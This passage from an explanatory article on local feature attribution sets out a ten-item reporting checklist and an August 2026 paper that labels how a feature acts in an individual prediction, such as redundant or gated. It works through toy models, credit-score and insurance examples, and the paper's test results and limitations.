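This statement would be enough for the applicant: "Raising your income by $10,000, with your debts and everything else unchanged, would leave your score at 610." A technical note could add that this is a local, full effect of a single feature, with the higher income as the baseline.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a longer, ten-item checklist for research papers. Besides the model, its output, the features and the reference data, it includes the number of samples and the random seeds, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. It also includes a sanity check, such as replacing the model's weights with random numbers to confirm that the explanation changes. It has no separate item for how a method counts interactions, which is only partly covered by the requirement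 to report whether the attributions add up to the prediction.

### Standalone and in-context effects side by side

The August 2026 paper *How do features act in an individual prediction?* proposes reporting both ends of the disagreement. Its "standalone" and "in-context" effects are the pure and full effects with marginal perturbation, so any difference between them is due to interactions. A label then describes how the feature acts in that prediction:

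| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Both effects are negligible. |
| Standalone | The effect is about the same alone and in context. |
| Amplified | The effect is stronger in context. |
| Reversed | The effect changes direction in context. |
| Redundant | The effect is weaker in context, and the other features alone supply at least half of what is lost. |
| Gated | The effect is weaker in context, and the other features don't make up for it. |

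The pure and full effects alone are not enough to assign the last two labels. Suppose two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are each high half of the time. One model returns 1 if at least one feature is high, and we explain a case where both are. Another model returns 1 only if both are high, and we explain a case where only x₁ is.

| Model | x₁ standalone | x₁ in context | Interaction | x₂ alone |
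|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both features are needed | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the first model, x₁ is redundant because x₂ already guarantees an output of 1. In the second, x₁ is gated because the low x₂ keeps it from affecting the output. Only the effect of x₂ alone distinguishes the two cases.

The labels describe a particular prediction and can therefore differ even when the mechanism is the same. For the applicant with heavy debts and a low income, income is redundant, because the debts already lower the score. For someone with heavy debts and an income $10,000 above average, income is gated, because the debts cancel the advantage. (Both labels assume the default thresholds and scores with a standard deviation below 100 points.)

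In tests on simulated data with three kinds of fitted model, the method correctly identified how a feature acted in 86 to 88 percent of cases. Labels based only on a feature's own Shapley value and its interaction value were right about half the time, because those two values cannot separate redundant features from gated ones. The new labeling rules worked about as well when applied to Shapley values, with the combined contribution of all other features included. Most of the benefit comes from these rules, not from the new way of estimating effects.

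On four real datasets, 45 to 57 percent of pairs of nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but its effect was standalone for one and amplified for the other. In the insurance model, smoking had a large standalone effect, which the context strengthened for smokers with a body mass index of at least 30 and weakened for other smokers.

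The paper also checks the in-context effect of smoking by switching each person's smoking status, and finds a correlation of 0.96 between the effect and the resulting change in the prediction. This is weak support because, for a feature with two values, the in-context effect is that same change multiplied by the share of people with the other value, so the correlation was bound to be high.

The labels also depend on the threshold below which an effect counts as negligible. Labels on fitted models matched those on the true functions 95 percent of the time with the default threshold, a tenth of the standard deviation of the predictions, but only 60 to 70 percent of the time with a threshold a tenth as large. The paper includes no user study, so it is still unknown whether the labels help people understand a prediction better than SHAP values do.
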